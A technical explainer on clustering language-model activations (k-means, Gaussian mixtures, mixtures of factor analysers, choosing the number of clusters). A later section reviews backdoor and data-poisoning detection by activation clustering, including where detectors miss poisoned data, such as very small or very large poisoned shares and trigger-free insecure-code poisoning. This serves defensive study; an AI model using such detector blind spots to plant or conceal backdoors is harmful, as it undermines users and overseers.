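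Taking σ² to zero changes the centroids more than the labelling rule. With equal weights and a common spherical covariance, the nearest centre has the largest responsibility at any value of σ², as *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) notes. K-means can also be connected to Gaussian mixtures without shrinking any variance. According to *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026), Lücke and Forster did this in 2019 by deriving Lloyd's algorithm from a truncated version of EM.

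### Why soft assignments are rarely soft

In thousands of dimensions, one component usually has a responsibility very close to 1 and the rest are close to 0. Responsibilities can therefore express graded membership, such as 60% one state and 40% another, but they rarely do so in practice and usually amount to a single label, as in k-means.

This happens because every dimension adds evidence. If two round components have equal weights, a standard deviation of 1, and means that differ by only 0.2 in each dimension, their bell curves overlap almost completely in any one dimension. But the logarithm of the ratio of their responsibilities is a sum over dimensions, so its average grows in proportion to d, while its random variation grows only as √d.

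| Dimensions | Distance between the means | Activations with no responsibility above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 100% |
| 100 | 2 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 0.7% |
| 2,304 | 9.6 | 0.0008% |

In *A Two-Round Variant of EM for Gaussian Mixtures*, Dasgupta and Schulman (2013) treat σ√d as the radius of a round Gaussian with standard deviation σ in d dimensions, because almost all of the distribution lies in a thin shell at about that distance from its centre. If the distance between two centres is large compared with d<sup>1/4</sup> standard deviations, which is about 7 in 2,304 dimensions, only a very narrow zone between the components is ambiguous, and hardly any activations fall in it. They also checked real data by fitting one Gaussian to each of the ten handwritten digits in 256 dimensions, and found that the closest two were 0.63 radii apart. The components in the table are only 0.2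 radii apart.

Even with many components, a mixture can assign a point almost entirely to one of them. *Fair Model-based Clustering* (2026) gives a lower bound on the largest responsibility for K equally weighted round components of equal width σ. If the squared distances from a point to its two nearest centres differ by G, the largest responsibility is at least 1/(1 + (K − 1)exp(−G/2σ²)). For K = 32,000, a gap of 30σ² guarantees a responsibility of at least 0.99. Squared distances in 2,304 dimensions are around 2,304σ², so a 1.3% difference between the two smallest is enough.

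A responsibility of 0.9999 is a probability calculated on the assumption that the mixture is correct, so it doesn't mean that the network is almost certainly in a particular state. If ten coordinates all carry the same information and the mixture treats them as independent, the log-likelihood ratio between two components is ten times too large. When two components split a single cloud, activations near the boundary can also get confident labels, although nothing in the data separates the two components.

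### Covariance types

The residual stream in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a full covariance matrix for its activations has 2,304 × 2,305 / 2 = 2,655,360 free parameters. Most of the practical choices in fitting a mixture are about how to avoid estimating that many for every component.

| Covariance | Free numbers per component | Total for 8,000 components | Shapes it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
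| Spherical | 1 | 8,000 | Balls of different sizes |
| Diagonal | 2,304 | 18.4 million | Ellipsoids aligned with the coordinate axes |
| Shared full | none of its own | 2.66 million | Ellipsoids that all have the same shape, size and orientation |
| Full | 2,655,360 | 21.2 billion | Any ellipsoid |
| Ten factor directions plus shared noise | 23,040 | 184 million | Ellipsoids stretched along ten directions of their own |

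Spherical components can differ in width, so they can fit the broad and narrow groups but not the streaks. Diagonal components fit the streaks only because the streaks happen to run along an axis. Rotating the streaks by 45 degrees gives each a variance of 50.1 along both axes, so a diagonal component fitted to one of them is a circle. This dependence on the axes is awkward for the residual stream, where the choice of axes is largely arbitrary.

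Using a shared full covariance is equivalent to applying one linear transformation to the whole space and then looking for round clusters. Unlike whitening, which also takes in the separation between clusters, this transformation equalises only the scatter within them.

Full covariance matrices can fit any ellipsoid, but estimating them takes a lot of data. A component needs at least 2,305 distinct activations before its covariance matrix can be inverted, and many more for a good estimate. With 100 million activations and 32,000 components, the average component gets 3,125. Storage is also a burden, since 21.2 billion numbers take up about 85 gigabytes at four bytes each.

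A factor analyser approximates a component's covariance by modelling the few directions in which the component varies most and treating the remaining variation as noise. Calculating a density then requires inverting a 10 × 10 matrix instead of a 2,304 × 2,304 one, and takes roughly 1% of the multiplications.

### Collapsing components

When the components of a Gaussian mixture have separate covariances, the likelihood has no upper limit, and a useless solution can score arbitrarily high. If one component is centred exactly on one activation and shrinks, its density there grows without limit, while the other components keep the density at the remaining activations above zero. In 2,304 dimensions, halving the width of a spherical component multiplies its density at the centre by 2<sup>2,304</sup>.

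A component with full covariance can collapse without shrinking to a point. Any 2,304 or fewer activations lie on a hyperplane, and the component can become infinitely thin in the direction perpendicular to it.

In a language model, a mixture component can easily collapse onto the activations of a special marker at the start of each text. In most of these models, each token draws information only from earlier tokens, so the marker has exactly the same activation in every passage. The variance of a component fitted to those copies can shrink to zero. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) leave the marker out when they model the distribution of activations.

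The standard protection is regularisation, usually by adding a small constant to every variance so that none can fall below it. The constant has to suit the scale of the activations, which varies greatly between models. A constant that is too large blurs genuine narrow clusters, and one that is too small leaves some components almost collapsed. Sharing part of the covariance between components also helps, because no component can shrink the shared variance on its own.

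Components can fail in the opposite way and end up with almost no weight. Dasgupta and Schulman remove these "starved" components but found that this is not enough, because two components with substantial weight can also share one true cluster.

### The mixture of factor analysers

Shafran and colleagues chose factor directions for their model of the residual stream. The method, a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), dates from a 1996 report by Ghahramani and Hinton, and Shafran and colleagues believe they are the first to apply it to language models. Each component describes its activations as

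x = μ<sub>k</sub> + W<sub>k</sub>z + noise

Here μ<sub>k</sub> is the component's mean, which they call its centroid. W<sub>k</sub> is a matrix with one column for each factor direction, and z holds the activation's coordinates along those columns, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The noise is independent across dimensions, and its variances form a diagonal matrix Ψ that all components share. The component's covariance is therefore W<sub>k</sub>W<sub>k</sub><sup>T</sup> + Ψ.

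Rotating the columns of W<sub>k</sub> within the subspace they span leaves the covariance, and so the likelihood, unchanged. The data can therefore determine the ten-dimensional subspace but not the individual columns that span it.

#### Fitting and reconstruction

Shafran and colleagues initialise the centroids with k-means on a sample of 4 million activations. They start with equal weights, random factor directions and noise variances of 1. They then train all the parameters together by gradient descent, raising the average log density on one batch of activations at a time. EM in its basic form would have to pass through all the activations before each update. Gradient descent is closely related to EM here because the gradient for each component is weighted by its responsibility. When responsibilities are nearly all-or-nothing, an activation has little effect on the centroids and factor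 directions of components other than its own.

To decompose a new activation, they calculate the responsibilities and then estimate its coordinates within a component as

ẑ = (I + W<sup>T</sup>Ψ<sup>−1</sup>W)<sup>−1</sup>W<sup>T</sup>Ψ<sup>−1</sup>(x − μ)

For one component, the reconstruction is μ + Wẑ, a centroid plus a local offset. Strictly, the full reconstruction is the sum of these terms over all components, weighted by responsibility, but Shafran and colleagues describe the method as using only one component for each activation.

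In a two-dimensional example, the centroid is (10, 0), the single factor direction is (3, 0), and the noise variance is 1 in both dimensions. The activation (15, 1) differs from the centroid by (5, 1). The formula gives ẑ = 3 × 5 / (1 + 9) = 1.5, so the offset is (4.5, 0) and the reconstruction is (14.5, 0). The formula treats a tenth of the horizontal difference as noise, because noise makes up a tenth of the component's horizontal variance, and all of the vertical difference as noise, because the factor direction is horizontal.

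Sharing Ψ protects against collapse, since no component can become narrower than the common noise, but it also means that components can differ in width only along their own ten directions. In every perpendicular direction, a region containing little except the token "National" must have the same variance as one about films of all kinds. If broad regions have more scatter in the remaining 2,294 dimensions, the shared noise will be too small for them and too large for the narrow ones. The likelihood may then favour covering a broad region with several components, even where one wider component would fit better if the model allowed it.

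#### The regions it found

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures of factor analysers on activations from layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components at each layer. Every component had ten factor directions. With 32,000 components, the centroids and factor directions for one layer of Llama contain about 1.4 billion numbers.

They sampled 250 components from each model and gave GPT-5-mini 25 passages that were highly probable under each component. GPT-5-mini labelled a component narrow if the passages shared a specific token or pattern and broad if they shared a theme. Three human annotators agreed perfectly with one another and with GPT-5-mini on a test set of 29 components.

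In Gemma, adding components increased the share of narrow ones, organised mainly around particular tokens, whereas in Llama most components remained broad and thematic even with 32,000. Shafran and colleagues suggest that differences in how the two models rescale activations and in the design of their attention layers may explain part of this contrast. If so, what a cluster typically represents depends on the model as well as the method.

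They also classified the variation inside components by comparing the 12 passages at each end of a factor direction. Broad components varied more often in meaning, and narrow ones more often in form, such as capital letters or punctuation. Variation in meaning became more common as the number of components increased, because a component that covers a single word varies mainly in how that word is used. One narrow region in Gemma covers the word "developing", and its directions separate developing symptoms, developing countries and drug development. The meaning and form labels are less reliable than the broad and narrow ones. On 58 directions, the human annotators' agreement was only 0.29 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and GPT-5-mini's average agreement with them was 0.44.

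Several neighbouring components often share a theme. In one region of the space, for example, separate components for happiness, surprise and other feelings lie close together. To measure how common this is, Shafran and colleagues found the three nearest centroids to each of 670 components from the models with 8,000 components. GPT-5-mini judged that 61% of the 670 had at least one neighbour with the same theme, 36% had at least two, and 20% shared a theme with all three.

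The first of these figures is hard to interpret without knowing how often randomly chosen components would match. If any two components had a 27% chance of being judged similar, 61% of components would have at least one match among three by chance. But only 2% would match all three, far fewer than the 20% observed. The matches are therefore concentrated around certain components, as expected if some themes fill whole neighbourhoods. A few vague components that resemble almost anything could have a similar effect. The search used plain Euclidean distance between centroids, which a few high-variance directions can dominate, so it may have missed some related components.

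### Heavy tails

A Gaussian has thin tails, so values many standard deviations from the mean are extremely rare. Statisticians often measure tails by kurtosis, which is 3 for any Gaussian and rises when extreme values are common. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) reports a kurtosis of 271 at layer 11 of a transformer.

That rules out a single Gaussian but is little evidence for or against a mixture. A mixture of two components with the same mean, one holding 99% of the values with a standard deviation of 1 and the other holding 1% with a standard deviation of 30, has a kurtosis of about 244. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) reports that an approximation to some of a network's layers worked on real activations but not on Gaussian data. Real activations clearly have structure that a single Gaussian lacks, but mixtures are meant to model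 such structure.

The thin shell offers a direct check of whether the activations within each component are Gaussian. If a component in 2,304 dimensions is correct, the squared distance D² of its activations should average 2,304, with a standard deviation of only about 68. A much wider spread means that the component has the wrong shape or that some of its activations are far more extreme than expected from a Gaussian.

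One-dimensional projections are a weaker test of whether activations are Gaussian. A random projection adds together many coordinates, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian even when the coordinates themselves are not Gaussian, so activations can fit well in one dimension and poorly in 2,304. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, derived a formula that assumes activations look Gaussian when projected onto random directions. Its predictions matched the ranking of 454 combinations of model and layer well, although in some layers the most extreme values went well beyond the 4.26 standard deviations expected from 100,000 Gaussian samples.

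Dasgupta and Schulman make a similar distinction. Their guarantees require data sampled from a Gaussian mixture, but for real data they recommend a weaker assumption, that the share of points in any sphere is roughly what the mixture predicts. This allows about √n of n points to lie anywhere, or about 10,000 of 100 million activations. They suggest that EM might then need a step to remove outliers.

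Even a few outliers can distort a component, because EM uses ordinary means and covariances. In a component with 3,125 activations, one that lies 30 times as far from the mean as the rest raises the total variance by 29%. In an MFA, a few such activations could determine one of the ten factor directions.

Luo and colleagues avoided choosing a shape by training a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, on a billion residual-stream activations. In plots of the top two principal components, its samples were barely distinguishable from real activations. Their main numerical measure, the Fréchet distance, compares only the mean and covariance of the two sets, so it can't show whether the finer structure is right. The diffusion model is also much less convenient than a mixture because it provides no list of regions to inspect and can be larger than the language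 model itself. The largest had 3.3 billion parameters, for a language model with about 1 billion.

### Activations unlike the training data

Like k-means labels, responsibilities don't show whether an activation is typical of its cluster, because they add up to 1 even when no component fits. For example, if two components on a line have means of 0 and 10 and standard deviations of 1, an activation at 100 is 90 standard deviations from the nearer mean, but that component's responsibility is still about 1 − e<sup>−950</sup>.

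Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that an MFA may reconstruct an activation poorly if it comes from a kind of text that was rare or absent in the training data, because the MFA may assign it to a component that describes it badly. Adding components improves coverage of the training data but does not ensure coverage of anything outside it.

Unlike k-means, a mixture also gives each activation a density p(x), which is very low when none of the components explains the activation. The distance D² can identify activations that are unusually close to a centroid, which p(x) misses because each component's density is highest at its centroid. D² is 0 at the centroid, but real activations should have values near 2,304.

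### Curved structures

Each Gaussian component is an ellipsoid with straight axes, so a mixture needs several components to follow a curve. *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012) describes a mixture of factor analysers as approximating curved surfaces with flat local pieces.

The number of pieces depends on the precision required. If eight equal straight segments approximate a circle with their ends on it, the largest gap between segment and circle is 7.6% of the radius. With 16 segments, it is 1.9%, so doubling the number of pieces cuts the gap to about a quarter. The same improvement takes four times as many pieces on a two-dimensional surface and 32 times as many on a five-dimensional one.

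Mixture components need not correspond to separate states of the network. If activations vary smoothly around a circle, for example, two fits with the same K might place the boundaries between components at different points. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding concepts in activations, represents a concept with a single MFA component. If the concept spans several neighbouring components, that one captures only part of it.

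## Choosing the number of clusters

A researcher must choose the number of clusters, K, before running k-means or fitting a Gaussian mixture. The right K could mean the number of states the network really has, or the number that makes the clusters useful for a particular task. Most standard criteria are meant to estimate the number of real states, and several of them work poorly on high-dimensional activations.

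### Why the error always falls

The lowest possible error E falls with every added cluster until each distinct activation has its own. This is because the best grouping into K clusters can be improved by placing a new centroid exactly on an activation that does not already coincide with its centroid. That activation's error drops to zero, and no other error rises. Lloyd's algorithm sometimes ends with a higher error at K + 1 than at K, but only because it stopped at a poor grouping.

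For the five activations used earlier to illustrate Lloyd's algorithm, the lowest errors for K from 1 to 5 are 71.2, 6.67, 4, 2 and 0. Choosing K to minimise E would put each activation in its own cluster.

### The elbow and the silhouette

With the elbow method, you choose the K after which the error E(K) falls much more slowly. One numerical version is to choose the K that maximizes E(K − 1) − 2E(K) + E(K + 1). In the five-point example, adding the second cluster lowers the error by 64.5 and adding the third lowers it by only 2.67, so the elbow is at K = 2.

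If the activations don't form separate groups, the error curve has no elbow. When activations spread smoothly over d dimensions, E falls roughly in proportion to K<sup>−2/d</sup>. Doubling K halves the error when d is 2, but lowers it by 13% when d is 10 and by 1.4% when d is 100. The curve still seems to bend when plotted, but the location of the bend depends on the range of K shown.

The silhouette compares each activation's own cluster with the next best one. Let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

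s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score is close to 1 for an activation deep inside a well-separated cluster, about 0 for one on a boundary, and negative for one that is closer on average to the members of another cluster. The researcher picks the number of clusters, K, that gives the highest average score across all activations. In the five-point example, the average is 0.71 for two clusters and 0.31 for three.

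The silhouette is undefined for K = 1, so it can't show that the data form a single group. It also shrinks in high dimensions, even when the groups are well separated. Suppose two round groups in 2,304 dimensions each have a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, and their centres are 9.6 apart. Almost no activation is ambiguous between them, as the table of responsibilities showed. Yet two members of the same group are typically √4,608 = 67.9 apart and two members of different groups 68.6 apart, so the average silhouette is only about 0.01. If the researcher first reduces the data to ten dimensions, including the one that separates the groups, the average silhouette rises to nearly 0.6. A fixed cut-off such as 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of dimensions.

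### The gap statistic

The gap statistic compares the error with the error on artificial data that have no clusters. The researcher draws several reference sets evenly from a box that just encloses the activations, clusters each of them, and calculates

Gap(K) = (average of ln E(K) over the reference sets) − ln E(K)

The usual rule is to choose the smallest K for which Gap(K) is at least Gap(K + 1) minus an allowance for random variation between reference sets. Unlike the silhouette, this rule can give K = 1.

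Outliers can determine the result because they set the size of the box. Suppose some activations are 30 times as far out as the rest, like the first tokens in the earlier example. The box is then so long in that direction that splitting the reference data in two removes about 70% of its error. If 1 activation in 128 is an outlier, as in that example, splitting the real data removes 88% of its error, so the rule rejects a single cluster only because of the outliers. If 1 in 10,000 is an outlier, splitting the outliers off removes only about 8%, and the rule returns a single cluster. It would do so even if the remaining activations formed the two groups from the silhouette example, because separating those groups removes only about 1% of their error.

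In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) tried using the gap statistic to choose between one cluster and two on real activations. They found it largely unsuccessful, even after reducing the activations' dimensions.

### BIC and held-out likelihood

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) applies to models that assign a probability to the data, such as Gaussian mixtures. It charges for every parameter:

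BIC = P ln n − 2 ln L

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is P ln n − 2 ln L, where P is the number of free parameters, n the number of activations and L the likelihood. The researcher fits mixtures with different numbers of components, K, and keeps the one with the lowest BIC. For 1,000 activations from the two long streaks, a second component with full covariance adds six parameters, so it lowers the BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 3 ln 1,000, or about 21. The actual increase is about 720, so BIC favours two components over one.

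In 2,304 dimensions, the penalty for adding a component depends heavily on the covariance type. The figures in the table are for 100 million activations and a new component that covers 3,125 of them, the average when K is 32,000.

| Covariance | Parameters added | Gain in log-likelihood needed | Gain needed per activation covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 2,306 | 21,200 | 6.8 |
| Ten factor directions, shared noise | about 25,300 | 233,000 | 75 |
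| Full | 2,657,665 | 24.5 million | 7,830 |

Spherical components fit stretched groups badly, so adding more usually improves the fit, and each one adds few parameters for BIC to penalize. Full-covariance components have so many parameters that BIC would allow few of them. The "best" K for the same activations can therefore be very large or very small, depending on a covariance structure chosen for computational convenience.

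If the mixture components have the wrong shape, the number of clusters K that BIC selects rises with the size of the dataset. An extra component keeps improving the fit slightly for each activation, so the total gain grows in proportion to the number of activations n, while the penalty grows only with ln n. BIC also treats tokens as independent, although neighbouring tokens share most of their context.

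Held-out likelihood avoids the explicit charge. The researcher fits each mixture on part of the data and calculates the average log density of m activations that it has not seen:

(ln p(x<sub>1</sub>) + … + ln p(x<sub>m</sub>)) / m

A mixture with too many Gaussian components starts to fit accidents of the training sample, and its average log-likelihood on held-out activations falls. The held-out set should consist of whole passages, because otherwise an activation's near neighbours may be in the training set. With 100 million activations, the log-likelihood may fall only at a very large K, since extra components also help to fit curves and heavy tails in the distribution. The best K then measures how many Gaussians it takes to approximate the distribution, which may have little to do with the number of recurring states.

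Held-out squared error is not a reliable way to choose the number of clusters in k-means. Splitting a single round cloud of activations in two lowers the error on new data as well as on the training data, provided there are enough activations to estimate both centroids well.

### A true number or a useful one

Asking for the true number of states makes sense when activations form groups with real gaps between them. The count should then stay the same over a range of settings and as more data is added. For language models, the evidence suggests that activations form groups within groups. For example, Shafran and colleagues found neighbouring components that share a theme.

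A small experiment by Rumbelow shows how two different numbers of clusters can both be right. Rumbelow took 300 prompts consisting of a number and two different colours, such as "40 (blue) red", and clustered the final-token activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at several resolutions. The prompts form three groups if labelled by final colour and six if labelled by ordered colour pair. The table gives the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when clusters match a labelling exactly and about 0 when they match it no better than chance.

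| Regions | Match with final colour | Match with ordered pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 29 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

Three regions is the right number for studying the final colour, and six is right for studying the pairs (a separate search found a setting with exactly six). The colour in brackets did not get its own regions at any resolution, because it always appears with a more prominent colour. In this case, knowing the labels in advance made it possible to tell which count was right.

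For a given task, the researcher can choose the K that performs best on held-out labelled examples. The best K can differ between tasks. In Rumbelow's concept-detection test, a dictionary of 5,796 regions did slightly better than one of 18,674. But classifiers that used all the regions at once, tested at a different layer, kept improving up to 20,295 regions, the largest number tried. Someone who plans to read every cluster may have time for only a few hundred.

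### Splitting clusters repeatedly

Hierarchical splitting produces clusterings at many resolutions from one run. A simple clustering study from 2026 applied it to layer 20 residual-stream activations from the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The study cut 50,000 documents from The Pile to their first 512 tokens and left out the first token of each, which gave nearly 25 million activations.

The clustering used a random sample of 1 million activations, centred and scaled to unit length. K-means with K = 64 produced the top-level clusters. Five successive rounds of K-means with K = 2 then split every cluster in two, giving 64 × 2<sup>5</sup> = 2,048 bottom-level clusters with an average of 488 sample activations each. Every activation in the full dataset was then assigned to the nearest bottom-level cluster. The label 46.01110 means top-level cluster 46 followed by the branches 0, 1, 1,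 1 and 0, so deleting digits from the end gives the labels of the coarser clusters that contain it.

Some splits follow recognisable distinctions. Cluster 14 contains nouns, and its first split separates physical things from social or abstract ones. The next level divides the physical things into objects and spaces, and the others into groups and concepts. Cluster 28 has separate descendants for "in" after a verb, "in" at the start of a sentence and "in" in medical text.

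Other splits are hard to interpret. The first split of cluster 2, which contains verbs, puts "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides. Elsewhere, a branch ends up with only one word. Such splits are expected because the procedure divides every cluster in two, whether or not there is a gap. The study gives examples of good and bad splits but doesn't count them, so it's unclear which are more common.

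Splits also can't be undone, so a natural group that the top level divides between two clusters stays divided. The tree makes it easier to change resolution, but 64, 2,048 and the two-way splits are still arbitrary choices. A test of cluster coherence could not show which of these choices were best, because scores were already near the maximum with 64 clusters. A researcher could instead split a cluster only when BIC or held-out likelihood improves, but the problems with those criteria would still apply.

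### Exemplar partitioning

In Rumbelow's exemplar partitioning (EP), the researcher chooses a distance instead of a number of clusters. The method takes activations as they arrive, centres them, scales them to unit length and measures distance as 1 minus cosine similarity. For each activation, it does the following:

1. Find the nearest stored exemplar.
2. If the distance is within the threshold θ, add the activation to that exemplar's region.
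3. Otherwise, store the activation as a new exemplar with a region of its own.

The number of regions can depend on the order of the data as well as on the threshold. Suppose the activations are directions in a plane, the threshold is 30 degrees, and the activations arrive in the order 0, 20, 45 and 35 degrees. The first becomes an exemplar and the second joins it. The third is 45 degrees from the only exemplar, so it starts a new region, which the fourth joins. If the activation at 20 degrees had come first, all the others would have been within 30 degrees of it, and there would have been only one region.

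To set the threshold θ before building the regions, Rumbelow chooses a percentile p, measures the distances between pairs of activations in sample batches, finds the p-th percentile in each batch and averages the results. With p = 8, about 8% of pairs are closer together than θ. This adapts the threshold to each layer, but Rumbelow cautions that the same percentile may not give equally fine distinctions of meaning in different layers.

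The method stops adding regions when a full batch of activations (16,384 for text from The Pile) produces no new region. If the undiscovered states together make up 1 in 16,384 activations, and activations are independent, a batch has roughly a 37% chance of containing none of them. Because the method can stop after any batch, it can easily miss rare states. Rumbelow did not measure how the number of regions changes if more activations without a new region are required before stopping.

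| Percentile p | Regions at layer 12, Gemma-2-2B | Activations used | Regions at layer 20, instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B | Activations used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | not reported | not reported | 18,674 | 11.9 million |
| 1 | 20,295 | 15.1 million | 5,796 | 3.6 million |
| 2 | 5,129 | 5.0 million | 2,037 | 1.6 million |
| 4 | 1,193 | 1.0 million | 686 | 0.57 million |
| 8 | 325 | 0.48 million | 226 | 0.29 million |
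| 10 | 203 | 0.34 million | not reported | not reported |

Halving the percentile multiplies the number of regions by about four at layer 12 and three at layer 20. If the model had a definite number of well-separated states, the count should level off over some range of thresholds. It doesn't in either column, so the threshold has replaced K as the arbitrary choice. The rapid growth also suggests that activations are spread unevenly, since with an even spread, halving the percentile would only about double the count. Crowded parts of the space largely determine the threshold, and sparse parts then need many regions.

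Once the threshold is fixed, however, the number of clusters depends on the data, unlike a preset K. Rumbelow used The Pile to set p = 8 at three layers of Gemma-2-2B, then built separate dictionaries for chat, mathematics and code.

| Text | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 58 | 73 | 89 |
| Mathematics | 50 | 62 | 54 |
| Code | 44 | 42 | 42 |

Chat occupies more regions than code at every layer, and the ratio grows from 1.3 to 2.1. Chat also occupied more regions in an earlier run at layer 12 with a different threshold. Comparisons within a layer are safer than comparisons between layers, because each layer has its own threshold.

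At layer 20, building stopped after 80,144 activations for chat but after 40,586 for code, so chat had more opportunity to produce new regions. The code also came from two collections of short programming exercises, which are probably less varied than code in general. The region counts may therefore reflect these datasets as much as how the model represents chat and code.

### Two clusters for poisoned training data

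Sometimes the research question determines the number of clusters, K. In a backdoor attack, someone adds altered examples to a network's training data, each containing a trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign, and mislabeled with a label the attacker chose. The network learns to assign that label whenever the trigger is present. K is then 2, because the training examples with that label should fall into two groups, clean and poisoned, which the network classifies alike for different reasons.

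Chen and colleagues used clustering to separate clean and poisoned examples. They split the last hidden layer's activations by label, reduced them to ten dimensions and ran k-means with K = 2. On handwritten digits with 10% of the target class poisoned, this was 99.97% accurate, compared with 58.6% for clustering the images themselves.

K-means with K = 2 splits both clean and poisoned data into two clusters, so the choice is between K = 1 and K = 2. Chen and colleagues compared the sizes of the clusters, since clean classes tended to split more evenly, and calculated silhouette scores. The scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, and one class of traffic signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison. The researchers suggested a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15. The most reliable check was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and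 see how it classified the excluded examples. This takes a lot of computation but doesn't depend on the geometry of the clusters.

The silhouette score performed much worse in later tests. In *PiDAn* (2022), clean and poisoned classes had the same range of scores, from 0.08 to 0.14. A cut-off of 0.10 detected just over half of the poisoned classes and wrongly flagged about half of the clean ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also found overlapping scores, though for weaknesses that arise in ordinary training, which the method was not designed to detect.

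Clustering can miss very small groups before anyone interprets the clusters. In *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (2022), the method found over 90% of the poisoned examples when they made up 10%, 15% or 33% of the data. It found none when they made up 2%, even though the attack still worked every time. This fits the earlier calculation that k-means merges a rare group with a common one unless the two are very far apart.

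In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) found a failure at the other extreme. Tamang's version flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of its class. The table shows averages over five training runs on chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of equal size.

| Data | Poisoned share of all images | Poisoned share of the target class | Poisoned images found |
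|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% |

In the last row, half of the target class is poisoned, so if k-means separated the two halves, neither was small enough to flag. Tamang thinks this explanation fits the results but did not inspect the clusters to confirm it. Raising the cut-off would cause more false alarms. Even at 35%, the method flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 images in two of the five runs, and none in the other three. Two of the clean digit classes that Chen and colleagues tested split 30 to 70, so this cut-off would have flagged them too.

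The method also needs a trigger, or something else that makes the network process poisoned examples differently. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports earlier work in which subtle triggers left the two groups poorly separated. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) used no trigger, but replaced safe code with insecure code that did the same job and left the task description unchanged. Activation clustering could not isolate the poisoned examples in any of three code-generating models.

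Some newer defences do not fix K at two. *GradSentry* (2026) describes one that uses HDBSCAN, a method that finds dense groups without a preset K, and another that clusters the gradients each example produces during fine-tuning. It argues that such methods still perform poorly when the clean and poisoned groups differ greatly in size.

### The most prominent difference

Even when a question has exactly two answers, the two clusters may separate something else. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) examined methods meant to discover a language model's knowledge without labelled examples. Their inputs were pairs of texts that differed only in the answer at the end, such as "positive" or "negative" after a film review. They removed the average difference in activations between the two endings, then applied several methods, including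 k-means with K = 2.

On ordinary prompts, k-means separated positive reviews from negative ones well in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Farquhar and colleagues then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. K-means now separated the prompts by that word, and its accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). It also failed to separate the reviews when they inserted a sentence giving a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the clusters matched her opinion instead. They point out that the activations might simply reflect whether Alice's answer matches the one at the end of the prompt.

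The activations still contained information about the review. A plot of the first three principal components shows two large groups for Alice's opinion, each with subgroups for the review. K-means with K = 4 might therefore have found both distinctions, but a researcher would need labels or other evidence from outside the activations to tell which one is the model's own judgement.

K-means was less likely to pick up Alice's view when that view was only implied. In this experiment, she answered example questions correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a direction in which a statement and its negation get opposite answers, matched Alice's view in almost half of its runs. K-means still identified company topics accurately. However, a plot again showed four groups, so k-means might have picked up Alice's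 view on another dataset.

The wording of the prompt affected k-means results even without a planted distraction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, k-means did poorly with a plain true-or-false prompt but better when the prompt began with an instruction to interpret each question literally, whether or not that instruction was addressed to a fictional professor. The questions and correct answers were the same in each case, so the wording had changed which difference between the activations was most prominent.

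## Starting points and whether the same clusters come back

Lloyd's algorithm always stops, but the clusters it finds depend on where the centroids start. If a second run with the same K gives different clusters, the first run's clusters are weaker candidates for internal states of the network.

### A start that never improves

K-means can stop at a poor grouping, depending on where its centroids start. For example, four activations might lie at (0, 0), (0, 1), (4, 0) and (4, 1), with starting centroids at (2, 0) and (2, 1). Each bottom point has a squared distance of 4 from the first centroid and 5 from the second, so both join the first. The top points join the second. The means of these clusters are the starting centroids, so the algorithm stops, with a total squared error of 16. Pairing the left points and the right points instead gives an error of 1. The first grouping explains 6% of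 the variance, and the second explains 94%.

The first grouping is a local optimum, meaning that neither step of the algorithm can improve it even though a better grouping exists. A local optimum can be arbitrarily worse than the best grouping. If the rectangle is w units wide, the first grouping has an error of w², while the best grouping still has an error of 1.

### Random starts, k-means++ and restarts

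The simplest method starts from K activations chosen at random. Two of the rectangle's six pairs of corners (both left corners or both right corners) lead to the poor grouping, so a third of random starts fail.

K-means++, which David Arthur and Sergei Vassilvitskii introduced in 2007, spreads the starting centroids out. It picks the first one uniformly at random from the activations, then picks each later one with a probability proportional to the activation's squared distance from the nearest centroid already chosen. If the first pick in the rectangle is (0, 0), the other corners have squared distances of 1, 16 and 17. The only bad second pick, (0, 1), therefore has a probability of 1/34, or about 3%.

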